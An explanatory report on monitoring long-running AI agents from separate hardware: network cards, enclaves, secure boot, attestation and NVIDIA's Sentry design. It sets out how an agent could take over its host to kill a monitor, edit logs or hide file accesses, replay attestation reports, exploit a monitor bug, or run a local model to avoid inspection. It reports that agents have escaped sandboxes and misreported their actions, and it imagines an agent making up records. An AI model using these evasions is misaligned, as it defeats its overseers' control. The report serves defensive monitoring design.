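# Monitoring long-running AI agents from isolated hardware

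## Why a monitor needs hardware of its own

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, running code and using accounts. Some agents work unattended for hours on machines that hold files and passwords and are connected to a network. The companies that run them therefore run monitors, which are programs that record what an agent does, compare it with a policy and step in when the agent breaks the rules. Monitoring from isolated hardware means running the monitor on a separate processor, or in a walled-off part of a processor, where the agent cannot reach it even after taking over its own machine.

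The underlying idea dates from the early 1970s. Interest in applying it to agents grew in 2026, the year when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026) said that it developed its monitoring product because agents had broken out of test environments, and that some of these agents had misreported what they did.

### One agent's path through a server

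Suppose a company asks an agent to move ten years of customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. The agent's model runs on an accelerator, the chip (usually a GPU) that does its calculations. The model takes in text and outputs text, such as a command to list the tables in the old database, but at this point the command has not yet run.

The text then goes to the host, which consists of the server's main processor, its operating system and its hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones). An ordinary program on the host reads the command, runs it and sends the result back to the accelerator as part of the next prompt. NVIDIA likewise says that GPUs generate the text while CPUs run the tools, prepare the prompts and check the outputs, and that one request can set off many such rounds. The passwords for both databases usually sit on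 the host as well.

Both databases live on other machines, so the agent's requests leave through the network card. In many newer servers this card is a data processing unit (DPU), with processors, memory and an operating system separate from the host's. Researchers also call programmable cards of this kind SmartNICs. *SNI-GNN* (2026), a paper about training neural networks rather than security, points out that a card between host and network can intercept and process data without taking time from the CPU or the GPU.

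The accelerator can be in a different machine from the host. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) describes NVIDIA's 2026 design, in which Vera Rubin systems run the models and Vera CPUs run the agents' programs. Messages between an agent and its own model then cross the network card too.

### A monitor on the same operating system

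The simplest place for a monitor is the host. In the example, the monitor logs every command and kills the agent if the agent opens the payroll folder. It gets information about which files the agent opens from the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Suppose an agent and its monitor run on the same machine, and the agent is migrating a database overnight. The migration stalls because the agent lacks permission to read one table. While looking for a way around this, the agent finds an unpatched flaw in the kernel and uses it to gain full control of the operating system. It can then stop the monitor or delete lines from the log. It can also leave the monitor running but alter the kernel function that reports opened files, so that the monitor never records the agent opening files in the payroll folder. In that case, the monitor would appear to be working normally the next morning, and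 the log would show no sign of the intrusion.

The attack has been known since at least 1972, when Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* described how an intruder with supervisory control can add to parts of an operating system, or temporarily replace them, to gain unauthorized access. Agents have since done something similar. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a design for confining rogue agents, cites audits which found that some agents had hidden their actions by disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. These findings show that such tampering has happened, but not how common it is.

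More software helps up to a point. Writing the rules into the agent's prompt is the weakest option. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that the rules then reach the model in the same input as the untrusted data they should control. Running the monitor in a separate container or virtual machine is much better, because the agent must then break a second barrier. But Abdollahi and colleagues note that agents have escaped from containers and virtual machines too. Whoever controls the hypervisor also controls every ordinary virtual machine above it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) likewise finds that an adversary with enough privilege at a lower layer of the system can bypass prompt filters, output classifiers and software sandboxes.

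There is still a reasonable case for keeping the monitor on the host. *Kairos* (2026), a software monitor for agents, treats the agent as fully hostile but assumes that the host works correctly. Where that assumption holds, a monitor on the host has the best information, because it can get a record of which process asked for which file directly from the operating system. A monitor elsewhere has to reconstruct this from network traffic or raw memory. Even NVIDIA (2026), which sells the hardware alternative, calls software boundaries essential and presents its hardware as an additional safeguard. The argument for separate hardware therefore depends on how likely an agent is to take over the host. Abdollahi and colleagues think this is likely enough to plan for because, they argue, agents have become expert at exploiting security flaws.

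### Domains, enclaves and what they rest on

A security domain is a part of a machine that the other parts cannot control and whose memory they cannot access, even through their operating systems. A DPU can be one because it has its own chips, provided its owner has blocked access from the host.

A processor can also create a security domain within itself, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor keeps all other software out of the TEE, including the operating system and the hypervisor, and can attest to outsiders what it has loaded inside. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE. Intel, AMD and Arm each have a version. The host still schedules the virtual machine and can delay it or deny it processor time, but cannot read or change its private memory.

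The isolation boundary has to separate the monitor from the agent, and its placement matters more than its strength. Abdollahi and colleagues observe that if the two share one confidential virtual machine, the monitor is safe from the host but still exposed to the agent.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Moving the monitor changes which components must be trusted, but doesn't remove the need to trust some. In Airlock, which puts the agent and its monitor in separate confidential virtual machines, the trusted computing base includes the processor, its firmware and everything in the monitor's machine, including a complete operating system kernel. For checks on a network card, *SADRA* (Rasifard, Farahani Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026) includes the control logic, its keys and stored permissions, and any firmware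 or management tool that can alter them. It is easy to forget that an administrator's login to the card also belongs in the trusted computing base if it can change the rules.

### Anderson's three requirements

The standard test for a monitor comes from the summary volume of James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers. Anderson's panel concluded that the hard problem was the "malicious user", who has legitimate access to the machine and can write and run programs on it. An agent with a command line is in much the same position.

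The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of permitted uses. One can picture the list as a grid, with users and programs down the side, resources along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The migration agent's row would have "read" under the old database, "write" under the new one and nothing under payroll. Whatever enforces the grid must meet three requirements:

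- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked, with no route around it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely, which the second volume equates with being able to prove it correct.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system that ran on the Honeywell 635. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

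Long unattended runs make every one of these requirements harder to meet.

*NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Nvidia's view that agents stray when they meet a blocked action, a bug, a missing tool or undefined instructions, and that long tasks add to the risk. A long task also gives an agent more chances to tamper with its controls. If each attempt to get round a control independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, that is about 1% for ten attempts and about 63% for a thousand. These numbers are only an illustration, and the risk is probably higher if the agent learns from its failures, because its attempts are then not independent. If a control fails in the second hour of an overnight task and nobody is watching, the agent can act without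 that control until morning.

Complete coverage is hard to maintain over a long run because the agent keeps opening new routes, for example by installing a package, starting a background job or handing part of the work to another agent. Even a monitor inside the kernel can miss some of them. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes such a monitor as always invoked, but of the 59 paths it counts, 43 go through the check, and it lists six system-call paths as still ungated. *Kairos* avoids the need to count paths by enclosing the agent, its tools, its memory and any process it starts, however late in the run, and letting effects out only through a few fixed channels for files, network and control. Isolated hardware also relies on forcing effects through a fixed point, which host software cannot move.

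Separate hardware helps least with the requirement that a monitor be small, because moving a monitor to another chip doesn't shrink it. A ten-minute job may need little more than a list of permitted commands. An overnight job produces thousands of varied requests, so designers may be tempted to add protocol parsers, classifiers and eventually a second language model to judge the first. Nobody knows how to test a language model completely, and, as *Ring-0 by Default* notes, a model that serves as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls.

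Rasifard and colleagues credit programmable network cards with two properties of a reference monitor: every remote request passes through the card, and host software cannot tamper with the checks. To gain assurance that the checks are correct, they had to separately build them as fixed hardware logic and prove properties of a formal model of the design. A commercial DPU with an operating system and general-purpose software is much harder to verify. The first property also covers only remote requests, so an agent that rewrites a file on a disk inside the host may send nothing through the card.

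### Three places to put the monitor

A monitor's location determines what it can observe. A DPU carries the host's network traffic and, in some designs, its storage requests. NVIDIA says its DPUs can also copy selected parts of the host's memory and work out from them which processes are running and which files and connections those processes have open. A monitor in a confidential virtual machine can instead be the agent's only route to files and the network, as in Airlock, so it receives each request directly.

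Hardware support for monitoring is less complete on the accelerator. Forough and colleagues describe a confidential mode on NVIDIA's H100 GPU that protects the GPU's memory and calculations. It shields the model's data from outsiders but does not check what the model is doing. A proposed "guarantee processor", a secure chip attached to the accelerator, would check the accelerator's work against agreed rules.

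| Where the monitor runs | What it can observe | What it cannot observe directly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processor beside the host (DPU) | Network traffic, storage requests that pass through the card, parts of the host's memory | The model's calculations; local actions that leave no trace in the memory it reads | NVIDIA Sentry (product) |
| Confidential virtual machine on the same processor | Each file and network request from the agent's virtual machine | Calculations inside the agent's virtual machine | Airlock (research prototype) |
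| Security processor on or next to the accelerator | The accelerator's work on the model | What the host does with the model's output | Guarantee processor (proposal) |

The marketing language of 2026 blurs the difference between the first and last rows. NVIDIA's monitoring software for agents, Sentry, runs on the BlueField-4 DPU and not on the GPU, but the company introduced it as "in-silicon agent monitoring", which sounds like a monitor inside the chip that runs the model. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a statement that Help Net Security quoted in October that agents would "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, from the German trade site Hardwareluxx, also says that the safeguards are not directly part of the GPU. Sentry works from the messages that pass between an agent and its model and from the contents of the host's memory.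 It does not observe what the model computes between receiving a prompt and sending a reply.

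## Proving that the monitor is genuine: secure boot and attestation

A monitor on its own processor is useful only if it is genuine. Suppose the company in the database example has installed one on every server's DPU, and its security team works in another city. Somebody with access to a card could swap the monitor for an altered copy that ignores the payroll folder. Asking the program for its name and version would not reveal the swap, because the copy can send the same answer as the original.

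Attestation solves most of this problem. The chip signs a report that lists the software it loaded, and the security team checks the report remotely. This depends on a private key that neither the agent nor the host can read, and on a series of checks that begins when the power comes on.

### Secure boot

The checks use hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length number, called a hash, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same hash. With a digital signature, the owner of a private key signs a text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner signed exactly that text.

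Secure boot uses both to stop unapproved software from starting. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* sets out the sequence for the company's BlueField DPUs:

1. Before the card is in use, the manufacturer writes the hash of a public key into fuses on the chip.
2. When the power comes on, the card runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can change. This code reads the full public key from outside the chip, hashes it and compares the result with the fuses.
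3. If they match, the code uses the key to check the signature on the first piece of software in the card's storage, and then starts that software.
4. Each piece of software checks the next one before starting it. If a check fails, the card halts or enters a special state.

The read-only code and the fuses are the root of trust, meaning every later check relies on them and nothing on the card checks them.

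Secure boot accepts anything with a valid signature, including an old version with a known flaw. Chips therefore often also keep rollback counters, which set the oldest version they will start. An application such as a monitor usually starts after boot has finished, so secure boot covers it only if the operator extends the checks to include it.

Secure boot also gives the security team in the other city no evidence that the monitor is genuine. NVIDIA provides a command that prints "GA Secured" for a card with secure boot switched on, but an intruder who controls the machine running the command can make it print the same words.

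### Measuring each component

To report what it loaded, a chip has to keep a record. Measuring a component means hashing it just before it runs. The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most PCs, combines many measurements in one small register. (The specification is TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019); TCG is the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body.) The register changes only by this rule:

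M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, M is the value in the register, and ‖ means writing one value after the other. The register resets to a fixed value, such as zero, when the machine restarts. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice.

To illustrate the rule with a toy hash, suppose the card loads its firmware, then a kernel, then the monitor, with hashes 17, 42 and 58. The card extends the register by writing the old value and the new hash side by side as one number and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. Now suppose someone changes one line of the kernel, and its hash becomes 43.

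| Component loaded | Register with the original kernel | Register with the changed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 00 | 00 |
| Firmware | 0017 → 17 | 0017 → 17 |
| Kernel | 1742 → 93 | 1743 → 94 |
| Monitor | 9358 → 46 | 9458 → 49 |

The final value is 49 instead of 46, although the monitor is the same file in both columns. The value also depends on the loading order, so loading the original monitor before the original kernel would give 78.

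The toy hash is not secure. An attacker with the changed kernel could get back to 46 by loading a fake monitor whose hash is 55, because 9455 also leaves a remainder of 46. With a real 256-bit hash, finding a fake monitor that produces the expected value would take around 2^256 attempts.

Each component must measure the next one *before* starting it. The changed kernel controls the card once it runs, but by then its hash is already in the register, and the kernel cannot remove it.

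### The report and who checks it

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties to an attestation. The attester is the device that produces the evidence, here the DPU. The verifier compares the evidence with the values it should contain. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. In the database example, the relying party could be the server that hands out database passwords, which would give the agent a password only if the monitor on the agent's machine passes the verifier's check.

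The verifier needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, and a list of the correct hashes. Birkholz and colleagues call whoever vouches for the chip the endorser, and whoever supplies the hashes the reference value provider. NVIDIA fills both roles for its network products, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A customer can write its own verifier but still depends on NVIDIA for the evidence and the firmware hashes.

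NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes the chain of six certificates that links the manufacturer to the key that signs an attestation report on BlueField-3, the generation before the one that runs Sentry. Three certificates come with the card's software image, and the manufacturer writes a fourth into protected memory during production. The card generates the last two each time it starts. These two contain hashes of the card's hardware configuration and firmware, so the signing key comes with a certificate that identifies the firmware in use.

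NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists eleven entries in the report itself:

- the firmware version and a device identifier;
- hashes of the firmware for the security controller, the network hardware and the card's Arm processors;
- two hashes of rollback counters and four of security settings.

NVIDIA publishes reference values for the version, the identifier and the three firmware hashes. It doesn't publish them for the counters and security settings, which are specific to each card, so an operator who wants to check those must record the right values itself.

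None of the eleven entries is for a monitor. A BlueField-3 report of this kind can show that a genuine card started the expected firmware. A company that also wants evidence about the monitor needs the firmware to measure the card's operating system, and the operating system to measure the monitor. Birkholz and colleagues describe such layering as a normal way to build an attester. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches BlueField-4 DPU* mentions secure boot and device attestation for BlueField-4, but those features alone don't show whether a customer can check Sentry separately.

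A complete check may also require more than one report. The DPU has a small management controller, and NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes a separate root of trust for it. One report covers the Arm processors and the network hardware, and another covers the controller. A verifier that requests only the first report would miss tampered software on the controller.

Forough and colleagues note that attestation evidence is useful only to the extent that the relying party can interpret the platform and code identity it describes. If the security team approved a monitor without examining it, a matching hash confirms that the card has the approved program, but not that the program works as intended.

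### Why each report needs a fresh challenge

Suppose the card runs the approved monitor on Monday and signs a report. On Tuesday an intruder replaces the monitor and carries out a replay attack by sending the verifier a copy of Monday's report. The verifier would accept the copy because its signature is valid and every hash is correct.

To prevent an intruder from reusing an old report, the verifier begins each check by sending a nonce, a long random number it has never used before. The card includes the nonce in its report and signs the whole report. If the intruder sends Monday's report on Tuesday, the verifier rejects it because it contains the wrong nonce. The intruder can't insert the new nonce without the card's private key, because the altered report would need a new signature. BlueField cards respond to these checks through SPDM, a standard protocol for checking devices, and NVIDIA's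 *SPDM DSP0274* (2025) includes the commands for challenging a card and collecting its measurements.

A signed timestamp could serve the same purpose, but it needs a clock that the intruder cannot change. Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have access only to an untrusted clock outside the TEE.

Even with a nonce, the intruder can forward the challenge to a healthy card in another server and return that card's answer. The reply would be genuine and recent but describe the wrong machine. The device identifier in the BlueField-3 report doesn't help much, because it gives the vendor and model, which thousands of cards share. The verifier has to know which key belongs to the card in this particular server, and the agent's traffic has to pass through that same card. Similarly, Birkholz and colleagues note that an employer may want to admit only the laptops it owns, and a manufacturer's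 confirmation that a laptop is genuine doesn't show who owns it.

### Reports during a run of several days

Suppose the card starts on Friday evening and passes every check, and the agent then works until Monday. On Sunday the agent sends a malformed message that triggers a bug in the monitor, and code the agent chose starts running inside the monitor's process. No file has changed and the start-up measurements are still those from Friday, so a new attestation report on Sunday night will match the reference values.

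A fresh nonce does not help here because it shows only that the signature is recent, not that the measurements are. Birkholz and colleagues explain that a device may store values from start-up and sign them much later, when a verifier requests them. They add that a device's state can change immediately after it produces a report, so a verifier can only set a maximum age for the reports it accepts.

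Re-attestation, which means asking for a new report at intervals, is still worthwhile because it can reveal that someone has restarted the card with different software or replaced the card. It also lets the verifier use new information. For example, if researchers publish a flaw in the monitor, the verifier can reject that version at the next check, even though the card's state hasn't changed.

A failed or missed check must have a consequence. Forough and colleagues describe verifiers that release secrets or authorise tools according to the measured code. This fits well with what *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) calls just-in-time provisioning, in which a system grants access rights when a task needs them and revokes them when the task ends. If the database passwords expire every ten minutes, and the password server requires a fresh attestation report before renewing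 them, an agent on a card that stops passing the checks will lose access within about ten minutes.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement for machines that malware prevents from restarting. A timer in protected hardware forces a restart unless it keeps receiving recent evidence of good health. Sunday's attack would not trigger this restart, because the reports still look good. But restarting the monitor on a schedule would remove code that exists only in its memory. The agent would have to wait during each restart, or it would regularly run unsupervised. The agent could also use the same bug again after a restart.

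Extending the register at runtime covers more of what happens between restarts. Whenever the card loads a new program, plug-in or policy file, its operating system first hashes the file and extends the register with the hash. In the toy example, the register was at 46 after start-up. If the operator then installs a policy file with the hash 20, the register moves to 61. If an intruder later loads a tool with the hash 33, it moves to 22. The card also sends a list of what it loaded, so the verifier can recompute the chain, confirm that it ends in 22, and find the entry that nobody approved.

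Checking files against published hashes suits a monitor, which should load few files, all of them known in advance. It suits the agent's own machine much less, because the agent may keep writing new scripts, and nobody can publish the correct hash of a script before it exists.

Runtime measurement also depends on the operating system that performs it. An intruder who takes over the card's kernel cannot remove earlier entries, but can load further programs without recording them. Sunday's attack loads no file, so it leaves the register unchanged. Attestation can't make up for a bug in the program it identifies, so the best protection against this attack is to keep the monitor small enough to verify, as Anderson's panel required.

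### Proof-of-Guardrail: a working system and its cost

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that applies attestation to an agent's safety checks. In their scenario, the untrusted party is the developer. A user chats with the developer's agent, and the developer claims that a guardrail (a filter that blocks unsafe inputs, tool calls or replies) checks what the agent does. The user can't inspect the server, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's prompts.

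The solution separates a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, from the private agent. The wrapper runs in an AWS Nitro Enclave, a TEE from Amazon's cloud service, which hashes the wrapper as it loads. The wrapper loads the agent only afterwards, so the hash does not cover the agent. Inside the enclave, a small proxy server is the agent's only route to a language model. The proxy intercepts the inputs, tool calls and outputs and passes them through the guardrail.

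For each reply, the enclave can issue a signed document containing the wrapper's hash and d = H(x, r), where x is the user's message and r is the reply. The user computes the wrapper's hash from its published source code and d from the conversation, checks that both match the document, and verifies Amazon's signature on it. Because d depends on the message and the reply, the developer can't attach the document to a different reply.

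Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100 and the agent's reply in another 100. The verification caught every change. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so the result mainly shows that the researchers had implemented the system correctly. They did not report trying to break into the enclave.

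They also timed two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki extracts factual claims from a reply and checks them by searching the web.

| Step | Without the enclave | With the enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's reply in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's reply in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

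These percentages are rough because individual times varied a lot (the standard deviation of the 2.83-second figure was 1.66 seconds). Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and to the network proxies inside the enclave. Signing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking one took about 5. Signing a report every minute for twelve hours would therefore take roughly 70 seconds, so frequent re-attestation looks practical, at least on this platform.

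The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw ($0.0104), mainly because the enclave has to hold a Linux kernel and all the guardrail's supporting software in memory. A twelve-hour job would cost about $2.30 instead of 12 cents. That difference hardly matters for a company migrating its customer records, though it might for someone running a free chatbot.

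Jin and colleagues are clear that nobody should advertise the proof as a proof of safety. They give several reasons:

- **The guardrail makes mistakes.** In their tests Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe cases, and 41% of the cases it flagged as unsafe were in fact safe.
- **The developer can study it.** Users can check the wrapper only because its code is public, so a malicious developer can search that code for inputs that fool the guardrail and then present a valid proof with a harmful reply.
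- **The wrapper may have flaws.** If the agent can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing developers to load only prompts and no executable code.

The user also has to trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the wrapper correctly and protect the keys. In these tests, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called it through an outside service, as it did the agent's own model. The proof shows which service the wrapper was built to call, but the user must decide whether to trust that service's answers.

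One version of the system lets the agent decide when to request a proof and leaves the user's message out of the signed value. Someone could then present a proof for the reply "No" as the answer to any question.

The possible flaws in the wrapper matter most for monitoring agents, because the agent and its guardrail share one enclave. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that this arrangement leaves a monitor exposed to the agent. Proof-of-Guardrail provides good evidence that a developer hasn't switched the filter off, but much weaker evidence that an agent hasn't compromised it from inside the enclave. A monitor on a DPU or in a separate virtual machine could use the same kind of proof without sharing a machine with the agent.

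### A loaded monitor and a well-behaved agent

Suppose the monitor runs on its own card, the verifier sends a new challenge every minute, and all 720 reports from the night match the reference values. The company then has strong evidence that a genuine card loaded the monitor the company chose, but weaker evidence that the monitor was still intact at six in the morning, because of attacks like Sunday's.

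Meanwhile, the agent found that several thousand customer records in the old database had no date of birth, which the new database required, so it made up the dates. Its actions stayed within its permissions, and the monitor correctly forwarded every request.

To find the invented dates, the company needs to compare the old database with a record of what the agent wrote, preferably one that the monitor has signed. More frequent attestation or a better root of trust would not have exposed the errors.

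## Inspecting traffic between the agent, its model and the outside

A monitor on a network card can build a record of the agent's activity from the messages that pass through the card. If these include the prompts and commands sent between the host and the model, the monitor doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account of what it did, and it can stop a command before the host runs it.

NVIDIA published a design for this in September and October 2026. It combines OpenShell, a software sandbox on the host, with Sentry, the monitor on the BlueField-4 DPU.

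### OpenShell on the host and Sentry on the card

OpenShell is an open-source program that runs agents in a restricted environment. NVIDIA (2026) lists four components:

- The sandbox holds the agent and limits the files and processes it can use.
- The supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy and controls its access to passwords and keys.
- The gateway creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies.
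- The policy prover checks mathematically that a policy grants no more than the organisation allows.

The prover is meant to catch mistakes that are easy to miss by eye. For example, the company might forbid all agents to write to payroll data, and an engineer might give the migration agent write access to the whole personnel folder. If payroll is a subfolder, the policy exceeds the limit and the prover should reject it. The prover can't judge whether the limit is sensible.

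Vellante (2026) explains in *Nvidia's scale-in play* that OpenShell supports existing agents such as Codex and Claude Code, so a company can keep the agent it already uses.

The supervisor runs outside the sandbox but on the host's CPU, so an agent that escaped the sandbox and took over the kernel could reach it. NVIDIA's host software has had serious flaws before. In 2025, Wiz Research disclosed a critical one that allowed escapes from containers through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which is separate from OpenShell (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*).

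Sentry is the safeguard for a host that an agent has taken over. Its DOCA Tower component inspects network traffic, and its DOCA Argus component reads the host's memory to identify what is running. DOCA is NVIDIA's software platform for its DPUs. NVIDIA also calls Tower a gateway, but the agent's messages pass through Tower and not through OpenShell's gateway.

The card is a substantial computer. According to WWT, a technology company that installs NVIDIA systems, BlueField-4 has 64 processor cores and 128 GB of memory, compared with 16 cores in BlueField-3.

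### What was available by December 2026

NVIDIA first presented the combination on 28 September as the Open Agent Safety Platform, which it called a reference design (a plan that other companies can build from). On 21 October it announced a broader version, the OpenShell Reference Architecture, and said it was available. But in its press release, NVIDIA also says that many of the products and features described "remain in various stages" and that customers will get them "when-and-if-available". The release gives no separate date for Sentry.

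The software half is further along. Digital Watch's *NVIDIA introduces infrastructure-level security model for autonomous AI agents* described OpenShell as an early preview, and by September OpenShell had reached version 0.1.0. In October ServiceNow released Arc, a long-running agent whose limits OpenShell enforces. On 1 December NVIDIA named ten US organisations that had adopted OpenShell, including CrowdStrike, IBM and Palantir.

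Those organisations may not be using Sentry, because OpenShell also runs on machines without a BlueField-4. There is less evidence that anyone uses Sentry. According to the October announcement, server makers were building systems, security companies were integrating support, and the banks BBVA and Santander were exploring the architecture. The Vera CPUs that run the agents in this design were due from NVIDIA's partners only in the second half of 2026, so few companies can have run the complete design for long.

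### One request through DOCA Tower

After the migration agent lists the tables in the old database, the program on the host sends the list to the model and requests the next command.

The message leaves the host through the card, where Tower intercepts it. Tower is built on Envoy, an open-source program for routing network traffic. NVIDIA describes Tower as a transparent proxy, meaning that the program on the host addresses its message to the model as usual and needs no setting to redirect it. An agent in control of the host could change such a setting, but it can't change how the card routes traffic.

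TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, normally keeps a message readable only at the two ends of a connection, so Tower has to be one of the ends. It presents a certificate in the model's name, decrypts the message and opens a second encrypted connection to the real model. Programs on the host will accept this only if they trust a certificate authority that the company controls. The agent would gain nothing by removing that authority from the host's list, because its connections to the model would then fail. Some programs accept only one specific certificate and will reject Tower's. The company must then block those programs or let their traffic through unread.

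NVIDIA says Sentry works beyond the agent's "reach and knowledge". The claim about knowledge is doubtful when Tower replaces a certificate, because any program on the host can check who issued the certificate it received.

Next, Sentry has to work out which agent sent the message. It combines the traffic with information about the host: the hash of the agent's container, the state of its processes and a list of approved software components. A network address alone is not enough when many agents share a machine, and NVIDIA says one rack of Vera CPUs can hold more than 11,000 agent environments at once. An access token alone isn't enough either, because one agent could steal another's. With the host information, a request that carried the migration agent's token but came from an unknown container would fail the check.

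Tower evaluates the request with Open Policy Agent, an open-source program for written rules. A simple rule for the migration agent, invented for this example, could look like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.agent == "customer-migration"
    input.destination == "company-model"
    input.method == "POST"
    input.body_bytes < 2000000
}
```

Tower would refuse any request unless all four conditions hold. The same request always gets the same decision, and an auditor can read the rule to see why. But a rule covers only what its author thought of. This rule would allow a prompt containing thousands of credit card numbers, provided it was under two megabytes.

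A company can add a classifier, an AI model that judges the text itself. It might detect the card numbers, or detect that the agent has drifted from its task. Tower then forwards the request or refuses it. NVIDIA warns that agents tend to stray when they meet a blocked action, so the agent's next few requests after a refusal deserve closer attention than usual.

The model's reply comes back through Tower, and checking it may be more useful than checking the request. If the reply contains a command to upload the customer table to a file-sharing site, Tower can withhold the reply before it reaches the host. If Tower misses the command, it can still catch the upload, which also has to leave through the card.

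Some commands, such as "Run cleanup.sh", reveal little on their own. The model probably wrote that script earlier, in a reply that also passed through Tower, but a rule applied to one message at a time won't connect the command to the script's contents.

### Inline checks and delayed checks

An inline check holds each message until the check is finished, so it can block the message, but the agent has to wait. An out-of-band check works on a copy while the original continues to its destination. This adds no delay, but the message has already arrived by the time the check raises an alarm. NVIDIA says Sentry's classifiers can work either way.

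No measurement of Tower's delay appears to be public, but tests of similar software suggest that encryption could account for much of it. *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* reports tests of Envoy on BlueField-3 by Tetrate, which sells products based on Envoy. With 2 MB messages, one core handled 5.8 gigabits per second, or about 3 milliseconds per message. Moving the encryption to dedicated circuits on the card raised the rate to 11.3 gigabits per second.

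That improvement would help Tower less than it seems to. Tetrate found little gain in throughput for messages below about 500 KB, and even a 100,000-token prompt is only about 400 KB. Tower also has to read message bodies. When Envoy inspected the body of each 1 MB message, the gain fell from 47% to 11%, because the inspection still ran on the card's ordinary cores. However, BlueField-4 has more and newer cores, and a few milliseconds of delay hardly matter when the model takes several seconds to reply.

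Classifiers are much slower. NeMo Guardrails, an older product that checks text with AI models, takes about half a second, according to an NVIDIA figure reported by VentureBeat. Jin and colleagues measured a similar time for Llama Guard 3. In December 2026 NVIDIA said that security companies had seen such models run up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX hardware. The table applies these figures to a twelve-hour job with 5,000 calls to the model, where each request and each reply is checked inline. The one millisecond for written rules is an assumption, as is a twentieth of the delay for a classifier running 20 times faster.

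| Inline check | Delay per message | Added to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 1 ms | 10 seconds |
| Classifier on faster hardware | 25 ms | 4 minutes |
| Classifier at the older speed | 500 ms | 83 minutes |

Eighty-three minutes might be acceptable overnight, but probably not for an agent that a person is waiting for.

An agent can do damage before an out-of-band check raises the alarm. An agent uploading at 10 gigabits per second sends 625 MB in half a second, which is 625,000 customer records at one kilobyte each. It therefore makes sense to check uploads, deletions and payments inline and leave routine reads to the out-of-band check. Replies that contain commands also suit inline checks. The host usually can't run a command until all of it has arrived, so if Tower holds the text back while the model is still writing, the only added delay is the check itself.

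NVIDIA also says that Sentry raises the number of agents a system can run by up to 20%. Some gain is plausible, because moving security work from the host to the card frees the host's processor, but the press release doesn't describe a test. WWT says that security software on the card has no overhead. It may add no load to the host's processor, but it delays any message that has to wait for a classifier.

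### Is the card on the only path to the model?

In its September announcement, NVIDIA says that BlueField-4 sits on the server's "only path to the model" in Vera Rubin POD systems, which are groups of racks that NVIDIA designs as a unit. The claim is plausible for these systems because the agents run on Vera CPU servers and the models run on other machines. An operator who controls this path can stop an agent from planning its next step by blocking its access to the model.

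However, a program that the agent has already started keeps running after the connection to the model is gone. The agent could also download a small open-weight model and run it on the host's processor, and messages to that model would never leave the machine. The download would pass through the card, so a strict list of permitted downloads is probably the best defence.

Inspection also depends on where the agent and its model run. WWT describes the computing unit of a Vera Rubin rack as two Vera CPUs, four GPUs, one BlueField-4 and four ConnectX-9 network cards. If an operator ran an agent on one of those CPUs and its model on the GPUs beside it, their messages could stay inside the unit. Keeping agents on separate CPU servers, as NVIDIA's design does, avoids this.

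#### Other networks

Large AI systems often have a second network, such as InfiniBand, for traffic between GPUs. WWT says that InfiniBand traffic on this platform runs through the ConnectX-9 cards and doesn't cross BlueField-4, although Argus can still collect some information about it from the host's memory. NVLink, which connects GPUs within a rack, bypasses the DPU too.

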